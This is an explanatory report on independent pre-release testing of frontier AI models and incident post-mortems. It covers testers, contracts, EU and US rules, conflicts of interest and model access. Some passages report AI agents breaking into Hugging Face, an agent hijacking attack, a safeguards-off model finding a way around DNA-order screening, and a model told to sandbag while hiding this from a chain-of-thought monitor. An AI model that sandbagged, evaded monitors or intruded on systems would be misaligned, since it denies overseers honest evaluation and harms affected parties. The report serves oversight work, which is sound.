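# Independent testing of frontier AI models before release, and the sharing of incident post-mortems

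## What independent testing before release and post-mortem sharing are

Independent testing before release means that people outside an AI company examine a new model before the public can use it. They look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, and dangerous behaviour, such as doing things the user never asked for. Post-mortem sharing means that after an AI system causes harm or comes close to it, the company writes down what happened and why, and gives that account to others who could learn from it.

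Both practices mostly concern *frontier models*, the general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a long proposal for outside scrutiny of AI companies, defines a frontier model as one whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. An unchanged model can therefore lose its frontier status as better models are released.

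### From training to release

A frontier AI model consists mainly of *weights*, a huge set of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. The developer first trains the model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing, adjusting the weights to reduce its errors. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, use tools and work through long problems. During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called *checkpoints*. Two checkpoints saved a few weeks apart can differ a good deal in ability, so a test result strictly applies only to the checkpoint the testers used.

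Before release, the developer adds *safeguards* against misuse. Some are in the model's weights, because the developer has trained it to refuse certain requests. Others are separate software that filters out dangerous questions or answers and flags suspicious use. If a model refuses to help design a pathogen, the tester can't tell how much it could help someone who got past the refusal. Developers therefore frequently give government testers a version with reduced safeguards or none, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI is NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the government.

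Release often happens in steps. A company's own staff may use a model first, then a few selected customers, then everyone. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, relies on this staging. It provides for a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access for up to 30 days before a model goes to "trusted partners", who also get it early. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers might keep certain dangerous systems only for internal use, where tests of public products would not find them.

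Outsiders can test a model at almost any of these points. The earliest is during training. Goodfire, one of four outside organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in late 2026, is to analyse models while they train, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Testing at that stage leaves the developer time to make changes, but the model will be different by the time anyone uses it. The near-final version with its safeguards on is closest to what the public will get, but testing it leaves the least time to fix problems before release. After release, anyone can test the product. Most outside scrutiny still happens at this stage, since most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products, according to Brundage and colleagues.

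An *open-weight* model is one whose weights the developer has published, so anyone can download, run and modify it. People often call such models *open-source* too, but strictly that term requires the developer to also release the code and enough about the training data for others to study how the model was made. Publishing the weights is enough to make misuse possible, because anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's filters and train away its refusals, and the developer cannot take the copies back.

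### Tests, audits and investigations

A *threat model* is an explicit description of who or what could cause harm, by which steps and with what resources. Testers use it to decide what to look for. For example, a criminal gang with little technical skill might want to extort money from a hospital. It would have to find a flaw in the hospital's software, write code that exploits the flaw, and lock the files before anyone notices. Testers can turn each step into a task and see whether the AI model completes it. A threat model can also describe an AI model that works against its own developer.

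Testers run this sort of test to answer a question about a model. A clear example is CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The centre has since changed its name, and its page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the assessment among its recent work.

An *audit* checks whether a company does what it says it does and meets the standards that apply to it. Brundage and colleagues describe an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. An auditor might check whether a company really restricts access to its weights in the way its safety policy describes. Auditing differs from testing in a way that matters in practice, because a model can do well on every test while the company's security is so poor that a thief could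 copy the model. Audits of this kind are only getting started. Six US companies that signed a White House accord in September 2026 agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 of that year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditor's stated job is to "monitor model safety", which sounds like testing as much as auditing, and people do mix up the two words in practice.

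Investigators start from an event and have a particular sequence of actions to explain, whereas testers have a list of possible actions to try. For example, after OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools) broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, outside evaluators examined what had happened.

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system causes harm, comes close to causing it, or acts outside what it was authorised to do. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes guidance of October 16, 2026, in which the three US agencies define a narrower term, "control incident". This is an incident in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. A fraudster who gets a model to write convincing scam letters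 has caused an incident in the broad sense, but not a control incident, because the model followed instructions.

A *post-mortem* is a written account of an incident that gives its timeline, its causes, and the changes the developer made afterwards. An announcement that something went wrong and that the company has fixed it is not a post-mortem, because nobody else can tell from it whether the same thing could happen to them.

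### Why developers' own tests are not enough

Developers test their own models, often at length, and know them better than any outsider does. The first reason to add outside testers is that developers have a conflict of interest, since a company deciding whether its model is too risky to sell is also racing its competitors to sell it. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early so that a launch can stay on schedule. This pressure can affect results even when everyone is honest, for example when a team gets two weeks for testing but wanted six.

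A company full of machine-learning engineers may also have few people who know how a biologist would make a toxin or how a power station's control system fails. Outside testers bring that knowledge and some scepticism, which helps because a close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts. Testers who work with several developers can also compare them and use good methods from one with the next.

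Readers of a company's own report also cannot check it, because much of the relevant detail is confidential. They cannot tell under what conditions the company ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result. Publishing more would help only up to a point, because the confidentiality is sometimes justified: a full description of a safeguard can help people defeat it. Someone independent therefore has to see the confidential material and say publicly whether the company's conclusion holds.

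Brundage and colleagues say that tests by CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. This is the right kind of evidence that outside testing finds problems, but it consists of a few reported successes and doesn't show how much the testers missed. The paper's many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do this kind of work and would do more of it if the proposal succeeded. Brundage and colleagues also acknowledge that if only some companies accept outside scrutiny, careless companies gain an advantage over careful ones.

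### Why testing does not replace learning from incidents

Even when testing goes well, it describes one version of a model on one occasion. After release, developers keep adjusting models, connect them to new tools and build new products around them, and users find unplanned uses for them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks".

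Testers also find mainly what their threat models lead them to look for, and even then they can measure the wrong thing. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives an example in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). If an AI agent books a flight and the tester checks only whether the booking is correct, the agent passes even if it made a huge mistake along the way. An incident shows what a system did under real conditions, including steps no tester had thought to examine.

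Some incidents happen before a model is released. The October 2026 guidance is for organisations that train and evaluate very capable agents, particularly unreleased ones with reduced safeguards. Testers learn the most about a model's abilities from a version without safeguards, but that version is also the most likely to do damage if it gets out of the test environment. Testing can therefore lead to a post-mortem, which can show testers what to look for next time or that their testing needs better containment.

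None of this justifies skipping the tests and learning from accidents alone. Many industries did adopt independent oversight after major disasters, but if a model could help someone start an epidemic, the first accident might do far too much harm to justify waiting for it.

### Voluntary commitments, 2023 to 2026

Outside testing of frontier models began mostly as a voluntary commitment. In July 2023, the Biden administration secured commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) reports that they agreed to internal and external security testing of their systems before release, and to share information across the industry and with governments. Analysts at the think tank CNAS (2023) pointed to an accompanying document that limited the commitments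 to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". On that wording, the commitments did not cover a new model that only matched its rivals.

Eight more companies joined in September 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) specifies that independent experts would do part of the testing and names biosecurity and cybersecurity among the main risks.

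The next round of commitments came at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. There, 16 companies agreed to a set of safety commitments and said they would publish frameworks for managing the risks of their models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. More organisations signed later. The text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) calls for companies to consider the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate", and gives independent evaluators and home governments as examples of who might do them. Under this wording, a company could reasonably claim to have met the commitment without involving outside testers.

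Anthropic and OpenAI made firmer arrangements on August 29, 2024, when each signed a memorandum with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up within NIST the year before. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from both companies for testing before and after release, and it planned to suggest safety improvements in collaboration with its British counterpart. Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were still not legally binding.

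In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI, dropping "safety" from its name. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* describes a shift in focus towards American competitiveness and foreign threats. Testing continued, and on May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier ones. The new terms also allow testing in classified settings.

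CAISI reported at the same time that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. That is a lot for a small office, but the total does not separate tests done before release from those done after, or show how often a result changed a developer's plans. These details have since become harder to check. The Associated Press reported that by November 2026 the centre, by then called CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Its budget was $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

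The June 2026 executive order kept participation voluntary and ruled out using its provisions to create a mandatory licence for new models. It covers advanced cyber capabilities and relies on classified benchmarks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside body to catch errors. People make the same objection to developers testing their own models, and it applies equally to a government tester.

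A developer first chooses its testers and agrees terms with them, including any the law requires. It then decides which version of the model to give them and what access they will have. The testers run their tests, sometimes from inside the company, and report their findings. The developer then decides whether to release the model. If something goes wrong, it writes a post-mortem and shares it. When a developer publishes a model's weights, several of these steps change, and open-source communities also become testers.

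## Choosing the testers and agreeing the terms

A developer can bring in a government institute, a non-profit or a commercial firm, and some use all three. The choice depends on what the developer wants from outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of frontier AI developers, lists confirming a developer's results and supplementing its expertise among the uses of outside assessments. These two uses can require different testers. A developer with no virologists can get useful help from a laboratory it already does business with, but that laboratory's approval would not reassure a sceptical public.

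### Who the testers are and who pays them

Government institutes can work with classified information, which no private tester can do on its own. CAISI could, for example, build a test around what intelligence agencies know about a particular hacking group. Its British counterpart, UK AISI, covers risks from chemical and biological misuse, offensive hacking, the manipulation of people's beliefs, and agents that carry out long sequences of actions by themselves. Taxpayers fund both institutes, so neither loses fees by reporting an unwelcome finding.

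They still need an invitation, because the agreements are voluntary. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, classes UK AISI as a "second party", along with the network of people OpenAI recruits to attack its models. The talk's "third party" category includes any user, journalist or well-meaning hacker who reports a flaw. By that definition, there is hardly any third-party testing before release, because only invited testers can access an unreleased model.

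Government institutes also differ in how much testing they can do themselves. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined three joint exercises by an international network of ten institutes. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and prepared test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and the paper found no record of Kenya running a model. A developer that wants a second government to check a result should therefore ask whether its institute can run the tests or only contribute to them.

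Non-profits are in a better position to publish. METR, a Californian non-profit that studies whether AI systems could escape human control, assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR says the exercise gave it more non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier outside evaluations had. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026), which advised METR on the agreements, says METR also prepared a private report for each company. The public report thus gave readers a comparison of four competitors that none of them could credibly have written.

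Other non-profits specialise in different risks. SecureBio works on biological risks, Apollo Research is known for testing whether models deceive people, and Transluce studies how models behave with users and investigates incidents. These groups are small. METR's founder writes in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR competes with AI companies for staff and that fundraising limits how many people it can hire.

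Donors pay for METR's work. According to METR's *Featured Research* page, it accepts no compensation for assessing risks, though companies give it access to models and free tokens (the units in which developers charge for model use). Running a powerful model through thousands of long tasks is expensive, so free tokens save a small organisation a good deal of money.

Commercial firms can test on a large scale. In 2025 the data company Scale AI announced that it would develop tests with the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, and run them for developers of any size. *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* argues that this would spare the government the cost of building its own testing operation. The example subjects were mathematics, reasoning and coding, and did not include bioweapons. Developers could also choose whether to share their results with the institute,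 so they could keep bad ones private.

A commercial tester usually has other customers and owners to think about. Meta bought a 49 percent stake in Scale in June 2025. If Scale tested a Google model today, it would be assessing a product made by a competitor of its largest shareholder.

No type of tester is best at everything, so a developer can divide the work by subject. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues) considers which organisations should build which tests, taking into account conflicts of interest and the information and skill each test requires. A test based on secret intelligence suits a government institute. A test meant to persuade the public suits a non-profit that can publish, and a large set of routine questions suits a firm with the staff to run it many times.

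### What the law requires

News coverage overlooks an important European rule when it gives the impression that outside testing is entirely voluntary. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), for example, describes evaluators as working "without a uniform set of rules", which is a fair description of the United States.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but does not require them to use outside evaluators. Developers may sign the Code of Practice and use it to show that they comply with the Act. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, note that the Code requires independent assessment in some circumstances. Under Appendix 3.5, companies that sign must have qualified independent external evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, meaning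 a risk large enough to affect society as a whole.

The appendix allows a developer to do without outside testers in two cases. The first is when its model is about as safe as a suitable reference model, or safer, with respect to the risk in question. The second is when it searched early but failed to appoint anyone qualified, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception could matter a lot because there are so few testers, and a company that searches in good faith might find that all the suitable ones are busy.

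A company can also decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025. It must then show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

European regulators have a separate power to evaluate models themselves or through outside experts. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, describes draft rules that would give the European Commission access to a model's weights, the infrastructure that runs it, and everything the developer's own employees can reach. Developers can't avoid this scrutiny by not signing a code. However, the Commission decides when to use the power, so a given model may still be released without independent testing.

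American rules are weaker. The companies that signed the White House accord promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted by NPR. Nobody can enforce the promise in court. Because of the word "or", a company could also keep the promise by hiring an auditor who reviews its paperwork and never tests a model.

Some state measures go further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, though a developer can comply by reporting that none did. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. These could expose a company that ignores its own safety policy, but a company might release several models between audits.

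California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405, another California bill from that year, would have set up a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Neither text would have required developers to hire a certifier or an auditor.

As the press reports, no US federal law requires developers to submit a model to outsiders before release. In Europe, however, companies that sign the Code must use external evaluators unless one of its exceptions applies.

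### The conditions in AEF-1

Where the law gives little guidance on arranging a test, developers and testers can use AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), a standard published in December 2025 by the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of testing organisations. Transluce's *Governance* page says that Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says that METR staff contributed to the standard. The testers therefore wrote the rules for their own independence, which is common in young professions but is a reason to read the rules closely.

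AEF-1 covers independence, access and transparency. For independence, it requires that the developer have no "organizational or financial control over the evaluator" and that the evaluator disclose any conflict of interest relevant to the work. The evaluator must also have analytic autonomy, which is Adan and colleagues' term for deciding what to examine, which methods to use and how to present the results. A tester who owns no shares in a company can still lose this autonomy, for instance if the company removes every test that might embarrass it.

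Evaluators must at minimum be able to put open-ended questions to the model, and ideally they can also study its internal workings. They need enough computing power and time to test the model properly, revising their approach after seeing the results. An evaluator who can only run a fixed list of questions once will miss abilities that appear with a better prompt.

Transparency means the evaluator explains its methods so readers can judge how much the results support the conclusion. "The model failed to build a working exploit" means little unless the reader knows how many attempts the model had and which tools it could use.

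The standard comes with a checklist that evaluators fill in for a particular evaluation. One question is whether any staff working on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors" (the system provider is the model's developer). Suppose someone on the testing team also advises a rival developer two days a week. If that counts as working for the rival, the answer is yes, and readers need to know what the person did on the project. If the adviser left the rival last month, the answer is no. Other items cover control by the developer and competitors' shareholdings. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early users of the standard.

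A completed checklist describes one evaluation. Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 assumes the evaluator already has enough access to do the work, so it doesn't address who gets that access or whether they will keep it. They examined twelve African AI evaluation projects and found that teams who designed their own tests but relied on others for computing power or models never got beyond partial independence. Most of the projects were academic, some were on African languages, and Adan and colleagues did the classifying themselves. Still, a frontier tester that relies on a developer for both models and tokens is in a similar position.

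### The clauses a testing contract needs

AEF-1 is a standard for judging evaluations, not a contract, so its conditions are binding only if the developer and the evaluator write them into an agreement before the work starts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for evaluators to work inside companies, recommends that such an agreement cover access, security, conflicts of interest and legal protection. In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum added its own demands in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. The letter also concerns evaluators inside companies, but most of its points apply to any outside tester. Together with AEF-1, these documents suggest the following clauses.

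- Scope: the contract names the version of the model, the risks under study and any claim by the developer that the tester is to check. The tester chooses the methods and may follow up on unexpected results without asking for a new contract.
- Access: the contract lists the systems, documents and staff that the tester can use. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that without clear rights a developer could restrict access partway through, just as the tester starts to pursue a worrying result. The list should also say what employees may discuss with testers.
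- Time: the contract sets a minimum period, which starts only when the tester has a working model and is extended if the developer delivers late.
- Security: the tester agrees to protect the developer's secrets, and the developer agrees to keep out of the tester's private notes and unpublished test questions.
- Payment: any fee is due whatever the result, and the contract states the value of free tokens or other help.
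- Publication: the tester writes the report. The developer may remove only certain kinds of information, and has a deadline for doing so.
- Disputes: the contract names someone who decides when the two sides disagree about access or redactions, and it protects the tester from retaliation.

In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, employees who aren't sure what the rules on staff contact allow will probably say less to evaluators, and a written list of permitted subjects would help.

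Security clauses usually concentrate on protecting the developer's secrets. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* mentions company-managed devices, limited sessions, background checks and activity logs. Testers also have their own systems for protecting confidential information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even within the organisation, which limit how much any one employee could leak.

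Testers also need to keep some of their work private from the developer. A developer that sees the questions in advance could train its model to answer them well, and one that watches every query could work out what the testers suspect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that it is hard to trust an evaluation if the evaluators have no privacy from the company they are evaluating. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also cautions against giving the developer too much control over evaluators' notes. One solution is blind testing, in which models are evaluated on data they have not seen, and NIST has started a programme of independent evaluations that uses it (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*). Activity logs are harder to deal with, because the developer needs them to detect a leak but could also use them to follow the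 tester's work. The contract could let only the security team read them.

The publication clause determines how much of the work the public can see. The Forum's letter would allow redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, but people can disagree about what those categories cover. After METR assessed the pace of Anthropic's research in November 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had "redacted a lot" (post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the missing details were commercially sensitive and might help others to speed up. Those reasons would fit at least two of the Forum's categories. A contract can narrow such disagreements by requiring the developer to give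 a reason for each redaction.

Few of these clauses help if the tester is afraid to use them. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models can lose their access or face legal threats. Some have therefore called for a *safe harbour*, a promise by the developer not to sue or punish people who test in good faith. The Forum also wants testers to have direct access to a company's board. Although board members are not neutral, they may have less at stake in a particular launch date than the manager responsible for it.

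### Whether the testers are independent enough

The sharpest criticism of these arrangements came at the end of 2026 in two posts by the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), he argued that the Forum's members are too close to the companies they assess, because billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all of them. He wondered how people would react if oil companies were in the same position. People involved in the Forum's work pointed him to AEF-1, and he responded by listing loopholes in it in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026).

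Bak-Coleman is right about employment. The checklist question covers only people who work for a developer while evaluating it, so it misses someone who left the developer last month or has a job offer there. Scientific journals ask about longer periods, 48 months in the case of *PNAS*. Bak-Coleman found that someone who had recently left OpenAI contributed to METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, and that the report's checklist did not mention the earlier job. He also found that a researcher who had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its account of the GPT-4o model later co-wrote a Transluce evaluation of that model.

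In another case, METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment, although a member of the team that assessed Anthropic in November 2026 was discussing a job with the company. METR disclosed the talks in the disclosure section of its own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them. AEF-1's general condition, that evaluators disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, is broad enough to cover a job offer. But the checklist has no question about job offers, so a less careful organisation could answer every question truthfully without disclosing one.

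The standard also offers little protection against conflicts of interest involving competitors. It bars the developer of the model under test from controlling the evaluator, but a rival developer could do so, and the evaluator would only have to disclose the rival's shareholding. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, one of OpenAI's outside assessors, in which Anthropic invested in 2025. It is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic still holds the stake or has any influence over the company, so this is only a possible conflict.

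The Forum's September letter partly closes this gap. It says that frontier AI companies in general should not own or govern an evaluator, which would exclude a firm owned by a rival. A minority investment might still be acceptable. Medical guideline committees are stricter. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let an expert with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion but not vote on the relevant recommendations.

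Family ties are a smaller problem. AEF-1 covers shares held by a spouse or dependant. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who gives his shares to his sister and then assesses her company. No specific question in the checklist would reveal this. The general condition on conflicts again applies, but it would reveal the gift only if the evaluator were candid.

A tester's future access is harder to protect. If a tester publishes a damning report, the developer may invite someone else next time, and nobody could prove why. Bak-Coleman is right that AEF-1 cannot address this, because the standard applies to a single evaluation and the threat concerns the next one. The Forum's letter calls for protection from retaliation and for funding that continues after an unflattering report, but it doesn't say that a developer must keep the same tester. A contract covering the next three major models would help,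 because the developer would have to break it to drop a critical tester.

The argument about donors is the hardest to settle. METR states on its donation page that it cannot accept gifts from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. The rule doesn't mention investors, who can have just as much money at stake. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving has a policy on its staff's personal investments, but such a policy doesn't cover the wealth that funds the grants. Adan and colleagues take a more relaxed view of philanthropy. They count grants as money under the evaluator's control, because the funder can't withdraw them at will during the grant period, but give only partial credit for free computing time from a provider. Both views have some merit, because a donor with AI shares can't easily interfere with a report in progress but can decide not to renew the grant.

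Bak-Coleman does not show that any of these ties changed a finding. He says his concern is the structure and how the public sees it. He also used AI extensively to make his chart of connections and invites corrections, so its links are worth checking before relying on them. Koivula and Tlaie do cite research on financial auditing in which similar incentives pushed findings in management's favour. They also recall how the accounting firm Arthur Andersen overlooked signs of fraud at Enron, which was also paying it millions for consulting. METR is funded by donors, which avoids that particular problem, but its founder wrote that the organisation is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

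Banning everyone with industry experience would be too strict, because most people who know how a frontier company trains and monitors its models have worked at one. Koivula and Tlaie add that former employees often can't sell their shares for some time. Requiring disclosure would have much smaller drawbacks. The Forum could add questions about the past four years' employment, current job talks and donors' shareholdings, and testers could keep anyone discussing a job with a developer off the team assessing that developer.

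### Pooled funding, accreditation and assignment

Better disclosure makes a conflict of interest visible to readers but doesn't remove it. The larger proposals would change who pays testers, who approves them and who chooses them.

With pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund and an independent board would distribute the money, so no tester would depend on a single client. Koivula and Tlaie, who argue for a new way to fund assessors, draw on the example of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. Because the association had to pay for explosions, it had a good reason to inspect strictly. An AI fund would have no such reason unless it also paid for harm caused by the models. Its contributors would also share an interest in lenient testing, so a voluntary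 fund could shrink after a harsh report. A compulsory levy would be safer, but it would require a law.

Independent testers need both money and the developer's cooperation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem is, "as always", money, but even a well-funded tester can't examine an unreleased model if the developer refuses to hand it over.

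Under accreditation, an official body would decide who is qualified to test. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposes a European body that would vet evaluators, review them periodically and check their methods. The proposal is partly modelled on the US board that oversees auditors of public companies. Accreditation could address several of Bak-Coleman's complaints, since an accreditor can demand employment records and withdraw approval from anyone who hides a conflict. It would also help a developer that doesn't know which of several new firms is competent. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes the profession as growing but still too young to provide the trust infrastructure AI needs.

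Competence in testing AI is hard to define. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers don't yet know how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems well. Official accreditation of immature methods could make people more confident than they should be. The risk grows if accreditation also protects a company in court, as the original SB 813 would have allowed. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group and a member of the Forum, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Accreditors could reasonably start with conduct, such as conflicts of interest and security, because other professions already have good rules for it. They could leave methods open until the science improves.

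A developer would tell a clearinghouse that a model was nearly ready, and the clearinghouse would assign a qualified tester with no disqualifying ties. Of these proposals, this one deals most directly with future access, because the developer could not drop a tester for writing a critical report. It would also stop developers from seeking out lenient testers.

The clearinghouse would be hard to run at first. With so few specialist groups, a random draw could send a biology problem to experts in hacking, and the people who know most about a developer's systems may have ties to it. The clearinghouse would have to match testers to risks, and sometimes accept a conflict of interest that it could only disclose. Developers would also have to agree in advance to admit whichever testers it sent. Companies that guard their model weights closely are unlikely to do that alone while their competitors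 choose their own testers, so the clearinghouse would probably need either a joint commitment by the main developers or a legal requirement.

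## Deciding which version of the model to hand over, with what access and for how long

In a testing contract, a poor choice of model version, access or time can waste generous terms on another. For example, a tester who gets all of a developer's internal records for three days won't have time to read them.

### Which version to test

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, SecureBio tested the version OpenAI expected to launch and a *safeguards-off* version, which had no filters or trained refusals (SecureBio calls it "railfree", and others say "helpful-only"). One task was to design genetic sequences that get past the screening DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the launch version refused, while the safeguards-off version found a known way around one commercial screening program on most attempts,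 though the method would be inconvenient for a criminal to use.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes assessing risk in two stages, first what a model can do and then whether its safeguards work. A version with the safeguards off suits the first stage, but the second needs the final version with all safeguards on.

Without a version that has its safeguards turned off, testers have to guess whether the model could have answered the questions it refused. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a 60-question test of the practical know-how needed to make biological weapons. Astra scored 63 percent, or 90 percent if every refusal counts as a correct answer. The expert baseline is 80 percent, so Astra's real ability could be above or below that of experts. OpenAI sensibly uses the higher figure to be cautious, but testing a version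 that answered the questions would have shown whether Astra scores above the baseline.

The contract should also say which safeguards are off. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI had switched off the biological content filters, but the model still had its trained refusals. It refused so many of the protein-design tasks that SecureBio (2026) could draw few conclusions from the rest.

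An early checkpoint is useful mainly for preparation. Testers can connect their tools, find out which of their tests have become too easy, and warn the developer about problems while there is still time to retrain. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, to learn how the system was built. CAISI then attacked the released product and found two new security flaws. When it combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent, the attack succeeded about half the time.

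Results from an early checkpoint may not hold for the final model, because further training can add an ability the testers looked for and didn't find, or remove a flaw they reported. The software around the model can also change. UK AISI found that up to 80 percent of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing on long simulated hacking tasks. The testers had no way to know whether summaries would still be missing after release. If they were, anyone monitoring the model through them would miss most of its reasoning.

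The usual remedy is to specify when a finding stops being valid. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one no longer holds. For a pre-release test, the developer could identify the exact checkpoint, tell the tester about later changes, and let the tester repeat a short fixed set of tests on the release version. A large change in the scores would reopen the assessment. The developer should also keep the tested version available so that others can repeat the work.

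Testers sometimes get access to the final safeguards late. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol's biology safeguards only after OpenAI had released the model to a limited set of organisations. The model refused 66 percent of high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse over 90 percent. Although the first customers already had the model, OpenAI could still act on this result before a wider release, which is a good argument for releasing in stages.

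### How much the tester can see

Researchers describe access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box, depending on how much of its internal workings a tester can see. *Outside-the-box* access covers information about the model, such as how the developer trained it. The fullest recent guide is *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

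With *black-box* access, the tester sends prompts and reads the answers, sometimes along with the model's *chain of thought*, the working it writes out before it answers. Charnock and colleagues also count access to checkpoints and versions with safeguards turned off as black-box access. These can be valuable because a tester who waited for the public product would find dangerous abilities too late and would have to work around its refusals and usage limits. Black-box access carries a low security risk because the tester never sees the model's internals.

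Black-box tests can't cover every prompt, so their results depend heavily on the tester's skill at writing prompts. They are also unreliable at finding *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger. The chain of thought helps testers tell a model that can't do something from one that won't, but it has become less dependable. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading the chain of thought caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. A chain of thought with no sign of deliberate mistakes is therefore weak evidence that a model is doing its best. Astra was following instructions, so the test doesn't show that it would hide its abilities unprompted.

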